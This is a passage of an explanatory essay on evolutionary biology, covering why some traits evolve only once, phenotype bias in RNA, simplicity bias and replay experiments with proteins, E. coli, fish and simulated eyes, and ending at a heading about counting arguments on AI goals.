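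A third system would probably be inefficient at first, and would lose to chlorophyll in dim light and to rhodopsin in bright light before selection had time to improve it. Ecologists call this a *priority effect*, because the outcome depends on which competitor arrives first. Burnetti and colleagues think that rhodopsin came first but could not block chlorophyll in this way, because even a crude chlorophyll system could help a cell build its body from carbon dioxide, which rhodopsin can't do.

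The model's crossover point agrees well with the light levels at which each system is more common in the ocean, so the two systems do seem to divide the ocean by light level. There is less evidence that this division has prevented other systems from becoming established. Nobody has seen a third system arise and fail, and we would also expect to find very few systems if new ones almost never arose. So the model shows only that living off light could be easy to evolve despite having evolved just twice.

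### Hard steps

The same uncertainty affects a well-known argument about human origins. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. He saw no reason for evolution and the Sun to have similar timescales. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took far longer, it would rarely evolve before its star died, but on the few planets where it did, it would tend to appear late. Carter preferred the second explanation and concluded that our history included one or two *hard steps*, meaning necessary steps that would normally take longer than the time available.

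Other writers have since proposed longer lists. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans, each of which seems to have happened once. Mills and colleagues point out that a step can look unique because it is improbable, because its first appearance prevented any others, or because it happened several times but only one lineage survived.

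*Paulinella*, an amoeba, illustrates the third possibility. The ancestors of plants and many algae gained photosynthesis by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this event as unique, but *Paulinella* gained photosynthesis in much the same way 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

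Mills and colleagues offer another explanation for our late arrival. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history so far had passed. Carter had assumed that nothing delayed our evolution, so this removes his main reason for thinking it was improbable. It doesn't show that human beings were likely to evolve once there was enough oxygen, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

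### Observers and their own ancestry

Evidence from our own ancestry has a further problem. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities: intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or on one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. We therefore can't easily infer which is true from our own existence, or from the existence of anything we needed in order to evolve.

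Even the timing of the steps may tell us little about how hard they were. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Three of the locks normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among those who succeed, each of these three takes roughly a quarter of an hour, and so would a lock that normally took a million years.

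This is because a hard lock has a small, nearly constant chance, λ, of opening at any moment. The probability of opening *n* hard locks at a given set of times is then proportional to λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ, whatever those times are. Making a lock harder therefore makes success rarer without changing the timing of the successes.

The time left after intelligence appears does limit the number of hard steps. Suppose a planet is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence appears with 1.1 billion years left, as it may have on Earth. With seven hard steps, only (4.4/5.5)^7, or 21 per cent, of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so that early. Hundreds of hard steps would be very difficult to reconcile with how early intelligence appeared on Earth.

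Traits that evolved outside our ancestry are better evidence, because observers could exist without them. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent of the planets with observers and that it exists on all of them. Finding it in bats then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved good memories and tool use separately from us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving brains like theirs from a simple nervous system was probably not extremely hard. Luck could still have played a large part earlier, in the origin of nerve cells, or later, between a crow's intelligence and a human's. The absence of a second species as clever as we are is also weak evidence about how hard such intelligence is to evolve, since the first such species may well prevent others from evolving.

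The echolocation example assumes that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all the observers who exist. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, our existence also favours theories in which more observers like us exist. Someone undecided between the two possibilities about intelligence would then consider the easy one 10^1000 times as likely before examining any fossils. Some people find it hard to accept that so little evidence could settle the question, and philosophers still disagree about which rule is right.

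A single origin shows that a trait can evolve from at least one starting point, but not how difficult it was to evolve. Even an easy trait would have just one origin if the first organisms to have it kept all others from evolving it. The date of an origin can be more informative than the number of origins. If a trait has a constant chance λ of arising per million years once conditions allow it, the average wait is 1/λ million years, so an early origin suggests that the trait was fairly easy to evolve. An early origin is weaker evidence that chlorophyll was easy to evolve, because the oxygen we breathe comes from photosynthesis and we would not be here if it had never evolved. Rhodopsin would be a better test, because our existence doesn't seem to have depended on microbes that use it to live off light. However, such microbes probably left no visible trace in the fossil record, so it is hard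 to tell when they first appeared.

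## When does rarity in design space predict what evolves?

Selection can't favour a trait until some organism has it. A useful form that almost no genotype produces may therefore never appear, while a less useful form that many genotypes produce appears repeatedly. The best evidence for this effect comes from RNA, because researchers can compare the RNA that evolved with the RNA that could have evolved.

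RNA is a chain molecule related to DNA, with four kinds of link called bases. Certain bases stick to each other, so the chain folds back on itself into paired stretches, called stems, separated by unpaired loops. Some RNA carries instructions for making proteins, but many RNA molecules do other jobs, such as speeding up reactions or controlling genes, and their shape affects how well they do them. The sequence of bases is the genotype, and the pattern of pairing is the phenotype. For short chains, a computer can predict the pattern from the sequence fairly accurately.

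### Natural and random RNA

Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, generated random RNA sequences of six lengths, from 40 to 126 bases, and used a standard program to fold both these and natural sequences from a large public database. They sorted the results into broad shapes, since molecules whose structures differ by a base pair or two often do the same job. For the longer sequences, a shape records how the stems are arranged but not the lengths of stems and loops.

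At length 126, the database contained 14,318 different natural sequences, which folded into 68 of the roughly 10^12 possible shapes. A million random sequences, out of about 7 × 10^75 possible ones, produced all 68. Across the six lengths, random sampling found 224 of the 225 natural shapes, and between a thousand and a million sequences were enough to find essentially all of them.

Random sampling also predicted how *common* each natural shape was. Dingle and colleagues compared the logarithm of each shape's frequency in the random sample with the logarithm of its frequency in the database, and found a correlation between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on RNA length (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). One exception was the cloverleaf shape of transfer RNA, which was more common in the database than predicted, perhaps because biologists have studied it so much.

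Martin and colleagues add that the 68 natural shapes are all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. If the 68 shapes were a uniform random sample of the 10^12 possible ones, the chance that even one would be among those 96 would be about one in 150 million.

### Drawing sequences or drawing shapes

The *phenotype frequency* of a shape is the share of all genotypes that produce it. When these shares are very unequal, biologists speak of *phenotype bias*. For RNA chains of 100 bases, Dingle and colleagues cite an estimate that the most frequent detailed structure has over 10^50 times as many sequences as the least frequent.

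There are two ways to draw an RNA shape at random. What Dingle and colleagues call genotype sampling draws a sequence, with every sequence equally likely, and takes the shape it folds into. What they call phenotype sampling draws from a list of all the shapes, with every shape equally likely. Only genotype sampling predicts natural RNA well. If the 14,318 natural sequences had shapes drawn evenly from 10^12, the chance that at least two of them would share a shape would be only about one in 10,000.

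That comparison slightly overstates the evidence, because the natural sequences are not all independent. Dingle and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but related species carry slightly different versions of RNA inherited from a common ancestor. Common descent can explain why many sequences share a shape, but not why the 68 distinct shapes are all so frequent among random sequences.

We could have predicted most of the 68 shapes in advance by counting sequences. If we counted shapes instead, each would be a one-in-a-trillion design, and it might seem astonishing that evolution found them. Counting sequences works better because mutation changes sequences, and shapes change only as a result. A sampling measure is useful for predicting evolution to the extent that it resembles the way new variants arise.

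### Why some forms are so frequent

A form is frequent if much of the genotype doesn't affect it. Dawkins's biomorphs, which are branching stick figures, are a clear example. Eight of a biomorph's nine genes set the directions and lengths of its lines, and the ninth sets how many times it branches. In Martin and colleagues' version, each of those eight genes can take seven values.

A figure drawn in two stages uses only three of the eight genes. The other five can take any values without changing the drawing, so at least 7^5, or 16,807, genotypes produce the same figure. A figure drawn in three stages uses five genes, so the other three can take 7^3, or 343, combinations of values. With five or more stages, all eight genes matter, and most such figures have only two genotypes, one a mirror image of the other. Each extra gene a figure depends on makes it about seven times rarer.

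The same reasoning applies to computer programs. Suppose a monkey types at random, as in Dawkins's example of cumulative selection, but a computer runs what it types as a program. A command of 21 characters can print "01" five hundred times. The monkey is far more likely to type those 21 characters than to type the 1,000 digits directly. Most strings of 1,000 digits have no such pattern, so no short command would print them.

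Mathematicians measure the complexity of an output by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can calculate this length exactly, so researchers estimate it, for instance by seeing how far a file-compression program can shrink a description of the output. Martin and colleagues give the following limit on how frequent an output can be:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

Here P(x) is the probability that a random genotype produces the form x, and K(x) is the estimated complexity of x. The constants a and b depend on how genotypes produce forms in the system, but not on x. If a is 1 and b is 0, the probability is at most about one in a thousand for a form that takes 10 bits to describe, and one in a trillion for a form that takes 40 bits.

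The bound means that complex forms must be rare, but simple forms can be rare too, as some simple biomorphs are. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions for the bound. There should be many possible forms and far more genotypes than forms, and the rules that turn genotypes into forms should be simple. The forms also need to be shapes or patterns, because a trait such as height or eye colour has no pattern to compress. Researchers have found this kind of bias towards simple forms in models of RNA, proteins and gene networks, and in some neural networks.

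Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, tested whether such a bias would survive selection. They simulated the evolution of flat shapes made from square tiles that stick together at their edges, a simple model of how proteins assemble into larger structures. Selection favoured shapes with 16 tiles, all of them equally fit. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17, about a millionth of the total, made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over a population.

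Selection explains why the winning shapes had 16 tiles, but not why so many were symmetrical, since symmetry brought no advantage. Symmetrical shapes need fewer kinds of sticky edge, so more genotypes produce them. Real protein complexes are also much more symmetrical than we would expect if every possible arrangement were equally likely. Johnston and colleagues think the cause is the same, though real complexes, unlike the 16-tile shapes, may differ in how well they work.

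### A race between two forms

It is harder for a frequent form to win if a rarer one is fitter. Take a population of 100,000 haploid organisms, which have one copy of each gene, so that a mutation affects the first organism to carry it. Form A appears once in a million births and has an advantage of 1 per cent. Form B appears only once in ten billion births but has an advantage of 10 per cent. Since a new mutation with advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading, the number of mutants per generation that go on to spread is about

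A: 10^5 × 10^-6 × 0.02 = 0.002

B: 10^5 × 10^-10 × 0.2 = 0.000002

The average wait for a mutant that goes on to spread is 500 generations for A and 500,000 for B. The first such mutant is an A about 99.9 per cent of the time, although B is ten times as advantageous. A then needs roughly 2,300 generations to take over, and the chance that a successful B appears by then is less than half a per cent.

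Making B fitter would not help it much, because fitness affects what happens to a mutant after it appears, not how soon it appears. Even if B were so fit that it never died out by chance, the average wait for it would still be 100,000 generations, and A would come first 99.5 per cent of the time.

B may still replace A eventually. If A's descendants can mutate into B at the same rate, this will take an average of about 560,000 more generations, which is not long for a species that breeds every year. But if B appeared only once in 10^30 births, the wait would be around 5 × 10^25 generations, so B would almost certainly never evolve. It would also never evolve if no mutation could turn A into B and A's rivals had all died out.

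In a much larger population, the rarity of B would hardly matter. Among 10^12 organisms, about a million As and a hundred Bs would be born in every generation. If neither form existed at the start, B would outnumber A after about 130 generations. Both forms would be as rare and as fit as before, but the outcome would be reversed. Rarity therefore predicts what evolves only when the rare form takes a long time to appear compared with the time available or the time a rival needs to become established.

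### Simulated races

Martin and colleagues simulated such a race with biomorphs. Each population started with 500 copies of one figure, and only two other figures could survive, both fitter than the first. A mutation of the starting figure was about 50 times as likely to produce the less fit of the two as the fitter one. They varied how much fitter each was than the starting figure and ran a thousand simulations for each combination. In most runs, the less fit figure took over before the fitter one appeared. The fitter figure did slightly better when the less fit one had only a small advantage over the starting figure, because the less fit one then took longer to spread.

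The simulation favoured the frequent figure in one respect, because no single mutation could turn it into the fitter one. Selection ensured that one of the two improved figures took over, but usually only one was present, so selection could not favour the better of the two.

Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008), in *The Ascent of the Abundant*, found a similar effect in simulated RNA. They folded every 12-base sequence, nearly 17 million in all, then ran 2,400 simulations in which a population of 1,000 evolved towards one of 12 target shapes for a million generations. Populations were more likely to reach frequent shapes, meaning those that many sequences produced. In the runs that failed, the target had never appeared, so selection could not favour it. Frequent shapes were also hard to leave, because most mutations of their sequences led either to the same shape or to another frequent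 one.

Populations can still reach the fittest shape most of the time. Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, also simulated chains of 12 bases, but gave the shapes random fitness values. With the pairing rules of natural RNA, more than 80 per cent of populations reached the fittest shape, even though some shapes were far more frequent than others. The two findings are compatible because chains this short fold into only a few dozen shapes, and Cowperthwaite and colleagues' most frequent target had only about 2,000 times as many sequences as their rarest, compared with the factor of 10^50 in chains of 100 bases.

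Success also depends on the landscape. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues review cases in which populations can reach high peaks even on very rugged landscapes in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026). They also warn that populations may not take a route even when no step on it lowers fitness. On biomorph landscapes, for instance, 32 per cent of simulated searches were still moving after a million steps, mostly between genotypes that produced the same figure. The rest stopped at a peak, but seldom at the highest one.

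### Rare overall but common nearby

The outcome of the race between A and B depended on how often each form arose from the organisms already living, which can be very different from its share of all possible genotypes. The fish whose fins evolved into legs, for example, already had bones, muscles and nerves in those fins. A leg was a much smaller change for them than for a jellyfish, although the share of legged designs in the whole space is the same in both cases.

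For RNA, a shape's share of all sequences is a fairly good guide to how often mutations produce it in a particular population. The sequences for a frequent shape are spread through the whole space, so a population can find some of them nearby wherever it is. Dingle and colleagues report that a new shape appears at an average rate roughly proportional to its overall frequency, and that the average wait for it is inversely proportional to that frequency.

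Biomorphs are less well connected. From one fairly typical three-stage figure, a single mutation could reach only 261 other figures out of nearly ten million. Among those 261, the more frequent figures tended to arise more often. But a rare figure could be one mutation away when a figure that was frequent overall was out of reach.

In a 2025 paper, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues test a version of the bound that allows for this. It replaces K(x), the information needed to describe a form from scratch, with the *extra* information needed to describe the new form once the old one is known. A mutation can then be likely to produce a complex form if it closely resembles the old one. They tried the bound on models of daily body rhythms, gene networks, seal teeth and proteins. It gave useful estimates in most of them, but it rarely met all three of their standards for a successful prediction.

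### What the RNA evidence leaves open

Every natural RNA in the database presumably spread or survived because it did something useful. A random sequence that folds into the same shape would probably not do the same job. Random sampling therefore predicts which shapes functional RNA will have, but not whether a given sequence will function. Dingle and colleagues suggest that evolution usually keeps the first shape that works well enough, and that selection then refines the sequence.

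This would help explain why the hammerhead ribozyme, a small RNA that cuts itself in two, has arisen repeatedly in nature and in laboratory experiments. Selection explains why self-cutting RNA evolved, but other shapes could presumably cut themselves too. Dingle and colleagues propose that the same shape keeps appearing because it is easy to find. If so, a convergent trait could be the most frequent solution that is good enough, and not necessarily the best one.

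Frequent shapes might also be better shapes, which would make it hard to tell whether they evolved because they are frequent or because selection favoured them. Cowperthwaite and colleagues found that natural RNA holds its shape more firmly than scrambled versions of the same sequences, so selection for stability could have favoured frequent shapes as a side effect. They also measured how unbroken the stems are, to estimate a shape's frequency. This measure distinguished natural from scrambled RNA better than stability did, so stability is probably not the whole explanation. They accept that some other useful property could still be involved.

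The broad categories also make the result look stronger than it would at finer detail. For chains of 55 bases, finding the natural shapes took about 10,000 random sequences under the coarsest description and about ten million under the finest. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 10^33 possible sequences. Still, anyone who claims that random sampling recovers the shapes of natural RNA should specify how finely they describe a shape.

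Ghaddar and Dingle (2023), in *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns*, looked at longer chains, using the coarsest description and 30,000 random sequences for each length:

| Length in bases | Possible shapes | Natural shapes found | Correlation of log frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^9 | 97% | 0.94 |
| 200 | 10^21 | 69% | 0.89 |
| 300 | 10^33 | 63% | 0.79 |
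| 400 | 10^45 | 47% | 0.44 |

The decline may be due to small samples rather than a weaker bias in longer RNA. At length 400, the random sequences folded into 12,149 shapes, or about 2.5 sequences per shape, which is too few to measure most frequencies accurately. Without a strong bias, the random sequences would also have been extremely unlikely to produce almost half of the natural shapes out of 10^45 possibilities.

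But natural RNA differs from random RNA. Ghaddar and Dingle trained a program to tell the two apart by counting features such as loops, bulges and paired bases. Given one natural and one random chain, each 1,000 bases long, it would pick out the natural one about 86 per cent of the time. Selection may explain some of the difference.

### Does the same bias shape whole organisms?

These ideas are much harder to test on animals and plants, because nobody can list all the bodies their genes could have produced. Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakatrin Mundorf, in a published comment on Johnston and colleagues' work, raised the example of brains, whose left and right halves often do different jobs. This asymmetry may be useful. If so, selection has favoured a less symmetrical design over a simpler one.

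Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, saw no reason to disagree. They noted that complex and asymmetric structures are common in biology, from molecules to whole bodies, and that symmetry is only one kind of simplicity. The branching of lungs and blood vessels, for example, follows fairly simple rules without being perfectly symmetrical. They also made two testable predictions. Early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones, because evolution has had less time to find rare forms. Random mutations should also tend to make structures simpler.

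The first prediction is not very distinctive, since many theories imply that complex bodies came later. *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026) observes that a general bias towards simplicity can seem at odds with the growth in maximum complexity over geological time, and that biologists disagree about the cause. Martin and colleagues see no contradiction, because selection may favour complexity and there are many more complex forms than simple ones. A mutation can therefore be quite likely to produce *some* complex form even though each particular one is very unlikely.

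The second prediction has some support. Martin and colleagues cite experiments in which mutations made mouse teeth simpler more often than more complex, apparently because a more complex tooth requires several coordinated changes. The evidence from leaves is more disputed. In *Developmental bias explains the evolutionary trend towards simple leaf shapes*, Malone et al. (2026) used a computer model of leaf growth to argue that mutation alone could explain a trend towards simpler leaves in flowering plants. A reviewer asked whether the timescales were realistic, and expected selection to play some part. Malone and colleagues say it is unclear how widespread and strong such biases are, particularly for complex traits like body form.

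Fly wings provide some counterevidence. If development limited how wings could evolve, we would expect their shape to change fastest in the directions in which development varies most. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the two, and it is negative. Development might still influence which way wings evolve without controlling how fast they evolve.

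Dingle and colleagues distinguish RNA shapes from the five-digit limbs of land vertebrates. They think five digits probably became standard because of an early evolutionary change that later lineages inherited, so a different number might be normal if the history of life ran again. They would still expect much the same short RNA shapes to appear in that case.

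## When evolution is rerun, what repeats?

Biologists can rerun small pieces of the history of life, though not the whole of it, with bacteria, viruses and single proteins. These reruns can show how far outcomes repeat and how far they depend on accidents such as the order in which mutations appear. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews this question. One team used a family of proteins to carry out the particular set of reruns needed to separate luck from the influence of the starting point.

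### Rerunning a protein

*Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (Xie, Pu and colleagues, 2021) studies the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control when an animal cell kills itself. These proteins act by binding to other proteins, including BID and NOXA. In humans, the family member MCL-1 binds both strongly, while BCL-2 binds BID but not NOXA. MCL-1 and BCL-2 have similar structures and descend from a single gene that existed before the last common ancestor of all animals, but only 20 per cent of their amino acids still match.

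The team wanted to start from ancient proteins as well as modern ones, so they reconstructed extinct members of the family. They compared the sequences of present-day relatives, worked out the family tree, and inferred the most probable amino acid at each position in each ancestor. They then made the ancestral proteins and tested what they bound. The oldest bound both partners, and the BCL-2 branch later lost the ability to bind NOXA. Because some of the inferred amino acids were uncertain, the team also made versions with the plausible alternatives, and nearly all of these behaved the same way.

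To evolve the proteins, they put each protein's gene into a virus that infects bacteria. They engineered the bacteria so that a virus produced infectious offspring only if its protein bound the desired partner. If the protein also bound an unwanted partner, most of the offspring were defective. The bacteria also carried genes that raised the virus's mutation rate. Each run lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

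Xie and colleagues started with six proteins and evolved each one four times, for 24 runs in all. Human MCL-1 and two of the ancestors bound both BID and NOXA, and had to stop binding NOXA while still binding BID. Human BCL-2 and two other ancestors bound only BID, and had to start binding NOXA.

Every run evolved the function the team selected for, but the resulting sequences had few changes in common. The proteins acquired 100 new amino-acid states, each a particular amino acid at a particular position. Of these, 73 appeared in only one run, and only four appeared in more than one replicate from more than one starting protein. Only one change appeared in all 12 runs selected to lose NOXA binding, and it cut off the end of the protein with no detectable effect on what the protein bound. No change appeared in all 12 runs selected to gain NOXA binding.

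### Measuring chance, contingency and necessity

In this experiment, *chance* means that runs from the same starting point under the same conditions have different outcomes. *Contingency* means that the likely outcomes change when the starting point changes. *Necessity* means that an outcome recurs in every run from every starting point. Binding to the right partners recurred in this way, but almost no features of the sequences did.

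A single run can't measure any of these, because an inevitable outcome and a fluke look the same when they have happened once. Several runs from one starting point can measure chance but not contingency. For example, all four runs from human MCL-1 acquired the mutation v189G, which strongly reduces NOXA binding. At least one run from the other two starting proteins lost NOXA binding without v189G, but someone who had tested only human MCL-1 might have concluded that the mutation was required.

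One run from each of several starting points has a different weakness. Pairs of runs from different starting proteins disagreed at 92 per cent of their acquired states, and without replicates it would be natural to blame this on the starting proteins. Yet pairs from the *same* starting protein disagreed at 78 per cent. Most of the disagreement would therefore have arisen anyway. On the other hand, changing the starting protein reduced the agreement from 22 per cent to 8 per cent, so it removed nearly two-thirds of the agreement that chance had left. One needs several runs from each of several starting points to see both effects. (Nothing in this design is specific to proteins, and one could use it on AI training too.)

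Xie and colleagues also separated the two effects with a measure of genetic variance, the probability that two randomly chosen copies of the protein differ at a position that varies. Let R be the variance within one run, S the variance among runs from the same start, and D the variance among runs from different starts. Then

D / R = (S / R) × (D / S)

The ratio S/R, which measures chance, averaged about 1.3, and the ratio D/S, which measures contingency, averaged about 1.8. Together, chance and contingency made the variance about 2.4 times as large as it was within a single run. Contingency increased with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, while chance stayed about the same. For proteins as far apart as human MCL-1 and human BCL-2, the team estimated that contingency roughly doubled the variance, about three times the effect of chance.

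These numbers depend on the conditions of the experiment. The populations were very large, selection was strong and mutation was fast, which should make outcomes more repeatable than they are in nature. But the proteins had to interact with only two partners inside a bacterium, whereas in an animal cell they must work alongside many others. That added constraint would have ruled out some of the sequences that succeeded in the laboratory, leaving less room for chance.

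### Why the mutations differed

To find out why the starting point mattered, Xie and colleagues took mutations that had produced the new binding in one protein and put them into the others. Eleven of the 12 transfers failed. The only successful transfer was between the two most similar starting proteins, and it worked in only one direction. Even when a protein's binding had stayed the same for hundreds of millions of years, other changes in its sequence had altered which mutations could change that binding. Biologists call this dependence between mutations *epistasis*.

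Chance mattered because each protein had several ways to acquire the new function. In each of the four runs, v189G reduced NOXA binding only alongside certain other mutations, which differed between runs and had no such effect alone.

The differences could also affect what a protein could evolve to do later. Xie and colleagues selected for proteins that bind NOXA but not BID, a combination that never arose in the family's history. Human MCL-1 evolved it readily. They then tried two evolved versions of human BCL-2 that had gained NOXA binding and so bound the same two partners as MCL-1. Both died out. They could still evolve to lose NOXA binding, but not BID binding. Two proteins with the same function can therefore respond very differently when selection changes.

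### Citrate in one flask out of twelve

The longest-running experiment of this kind uses whole bacteria. On 24 February 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations from a single genotype of the gut bacterium *E. coli* (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). The populations live in identical flasks with a small supply of glucose. Researchers move 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium every day and freeze a sample every 500 generations.

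Growth in these flasks has been highly repeatable. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter than the ancestor over 50,000 generations, but two typical populations differ in fitness by only a few per cent.

The medium also contains citrate, with about 12 times as many molecules of it as of glucose. The recipe dates from 1950 and included extra citrate for a purpose unrelated to Lenski's experiment. The ancestral bacteria could not feed on citrate when oxygen was present, but after about 31,500 generations, cells in one population could. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. A mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put a copy of a transporter gene next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The transporter brought citrate into the cell, but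 only in exchange for succinate and similar compounds. A later mutation let the cells bring those compounds back in, and by 33,000 generations their descendants dominated the flask. None of the other 11 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen during the first 30 years of the experiment.

One success in 12 populations is weak evidence about how likely success was. If every population had the same chance, the result would be compatible with any chance from about 0.2 to 38 per cent. The result also doesn't show whether the successful population happened to get one rare mutation, or whether its earlier mutations had made success more likely.

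Zachary Blount and colleagues revived cells frozen at different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. Citrate use seldom returned. When it did, the cells always came from generation 20,000 or later, and more often from shortly before the trait first appeared. Something in the population's history had therefore made citrate use more likely to evolve.

Leon and colleagues looked for the cause by inserting the first citrate mutation into the ancestor and into 23 strains that lived before citrate use evolved. They expected the mutation to become more useful over time, but it already seemed to give the ancestor an advantage of about 1 per cent, though this was close to the smallest difference they could measure. In the strain where it originally arose, the advantage was just over 2 per cent. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 other strains, and in five of those it reduced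 fitness by more than 20 per cent.

Researchers concluded that any early citrate users would have lost to competitors with more valuable mutations for living on glucose. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Citrate use became likely to succeed only after further mutations had removed the harm and adaptation to glucose had slowed. The slowdown gave cells with a slight advantage time to improve before rivals replaced them.

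All 12 populations began with the same genotype, so they can't show how a different one would have evolved. Minnich and Hovde argue in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that all 12 would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had chosen another common strain, because his lacks a working copy of a key gene. Taylor reports in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* that other scientists obtained citrate users sooner by changing the conditions of the experiment. Citrate use was rare for one strain in one medium, and we can't infer from this that *E. coli* in general has difficulty evolving it.

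### When mechanisms repeat

When evolution is rerun, the same function often evolves again through a different mechanism. Selection acts on what a design does, and usually more than one mechanism can do it. Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013), in *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, found this pattern in a plant virus when they moved 60 lineages that had adapted to various host plants to tobacco. After 15 rounds of infection, the earlier differences in how well the lineages infected plants and how much harm they did had largely disappeared. But the lineages still had 68 of the 94 mutations from their earlier hosts, and about nine in ten of their new mutations were unique to one lineage.

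Even the trait under selection does not always converge, at least within 1,000 generations. Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, grew *E. coli* populations on four foods for 1,000 generations, then moved them all to one new environment for another 1,000. The populations' final fitness depended on their earlier food, but which genes mutated in the new environment apparently did not. The researchers found only 31 new mutations, so they could have missed a modest effect of the earlier food on the genes involved.

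A mechanism is more likely to repeat when few others would work. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues selected human BCL-2 only for continuing to bind BID, and not for or against binding NOXA. Between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the viruses gained NOXA binding anyway. The team sequenced 12 of them, and 11 had the same mutation, which was also common when they selected for NOXA binding directly. So the mutation recurred because that starting protein had few other ways to bind NOXA while still binding BID, not because selection favoured it over many alternatives.

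Fish that live in poisonous springs may be a natural example of evolution being rerun. Ten lineages of livebearing fish have colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, which stops cells from using oxygen. In *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (2026), Tobler, Greenway and Kelley measured the activity of 11,390 genes in the gills of these fish and of relatives from ordinary water. For each of the 45 possible pairs of spring lineages, they counted the genes whose activity had shifted in both. The count ranged from 0 to 412. It was higher for pairs from springs with similar climates and water chemistry, but not for closely related pairs.

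This seems to conflict with the protein experiment, where the distance between starting points mattered a lot. Tobler and colleagues suggest that even fish separated by 40 million years of evolution had much the same few ways to adapt, because hydrogen sulfide attacks machinery that nearly all animals share, and the genes for breaking it down are also ancient. Several of those genes were among those that shifted most consistently, and the most consistent gene of all shifted in 38 of the 45 pairs.

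Three of the species live in the same spring and share many of the same shifts in gene activity, but earlier work found little sign that their genomes had converged. Tobler and colleagues think this partly reconciles Gould with Conway Morris, since history may matter more for genomes and selection more for traits. The shifts may not all be inherited, because gene activity can also change during a fish's life in response to the poison. Studies of one of the species suggest that most of the difference is inherited, but nobody has shown this for all ten lineages.

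Repetition is also easier when the variants already exist. Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, used 30 years of records to follow ten populations of a Californian stick insect, each for at least a decade. Some of the insects are plain green and others have a white stripe. In all ten populations, when the share of striped insects rose one year, it tended to fall the next. The populations were close to independent, because they are mostly kilometres apart and an insect moves only about 12 metres in its life.

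Random ups and downs alone would produce a similar pattern, because an unusually high year usually comes before a lower one. Field experiments are therefore important evidence, and they showed that each form does better when it is rare, likely because birds learn to look for whichever form is common. Both forms were already present, so no population needed a new mutation.

New traits are less predictable, and Nosil and colleagues point out that a trait can repeat more or less reliably than its genetic basis. A stripe that requires one particular mutation will seldom evolve, but when it does, it will have the same genetic basis each time. If mutations in many different genes can each contribute to a stripe, stripes will evolve often, but their genetic basis will differ each time.

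### Changing the task

These experiments all kept the selection the same and looked at how much the results varied. Another approach is to change what is selected for and see whether the design changes too. Tiwary, Young and colleagues did this with simulated eyes in *What if eye...?* (2025). Their team included Dan-Eric Nilsson, whose earlier model of eye evolution followed a preset sequence of steps. The new simulation used a search to find the steps instead.

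Tiwary and colleagues began their search with simple agents that had one eye containing a single light receptor. Mutations could add, remove or move eyes and receptors. Each new agent learned to behave from scratch by trial and error, and agents that scored well had more influence on the next generation's designs. One task was to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most of these agents had seven small eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. The other task was to tell food from poison that looked almost the same. Those agents typically evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. The researchers ran each task five times with different random numbers.

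They then gave the food-finding agents fixed eyes and let only the pupil evolve. It shrank almost to a pinhole, which made the image sharper but darker. After 30 generations, they also let the shape and refractive index of a transparent element in the eye mutate. Performance fell at first, but over later generations the element became a focusing lens and the pupil widened again. The agents were rewarded for reaching food, not for sharp images, so lenses evolved only because they helped with the task.

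The simulation is much simpler than nature, and its designers chose which features could mutate. The maze agents did not evolve the compound eyes that most insects have, probably because the model leaves out some of the advantages of such eyes. The runs are good evidence that the task affects what kind of eye evolves. But they all started from variations on the same one-eyed agent, so they don't show whether agents that started with a different kind of eye would have evolved the same designs.

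## Do counting arguments about AI goals hold up?

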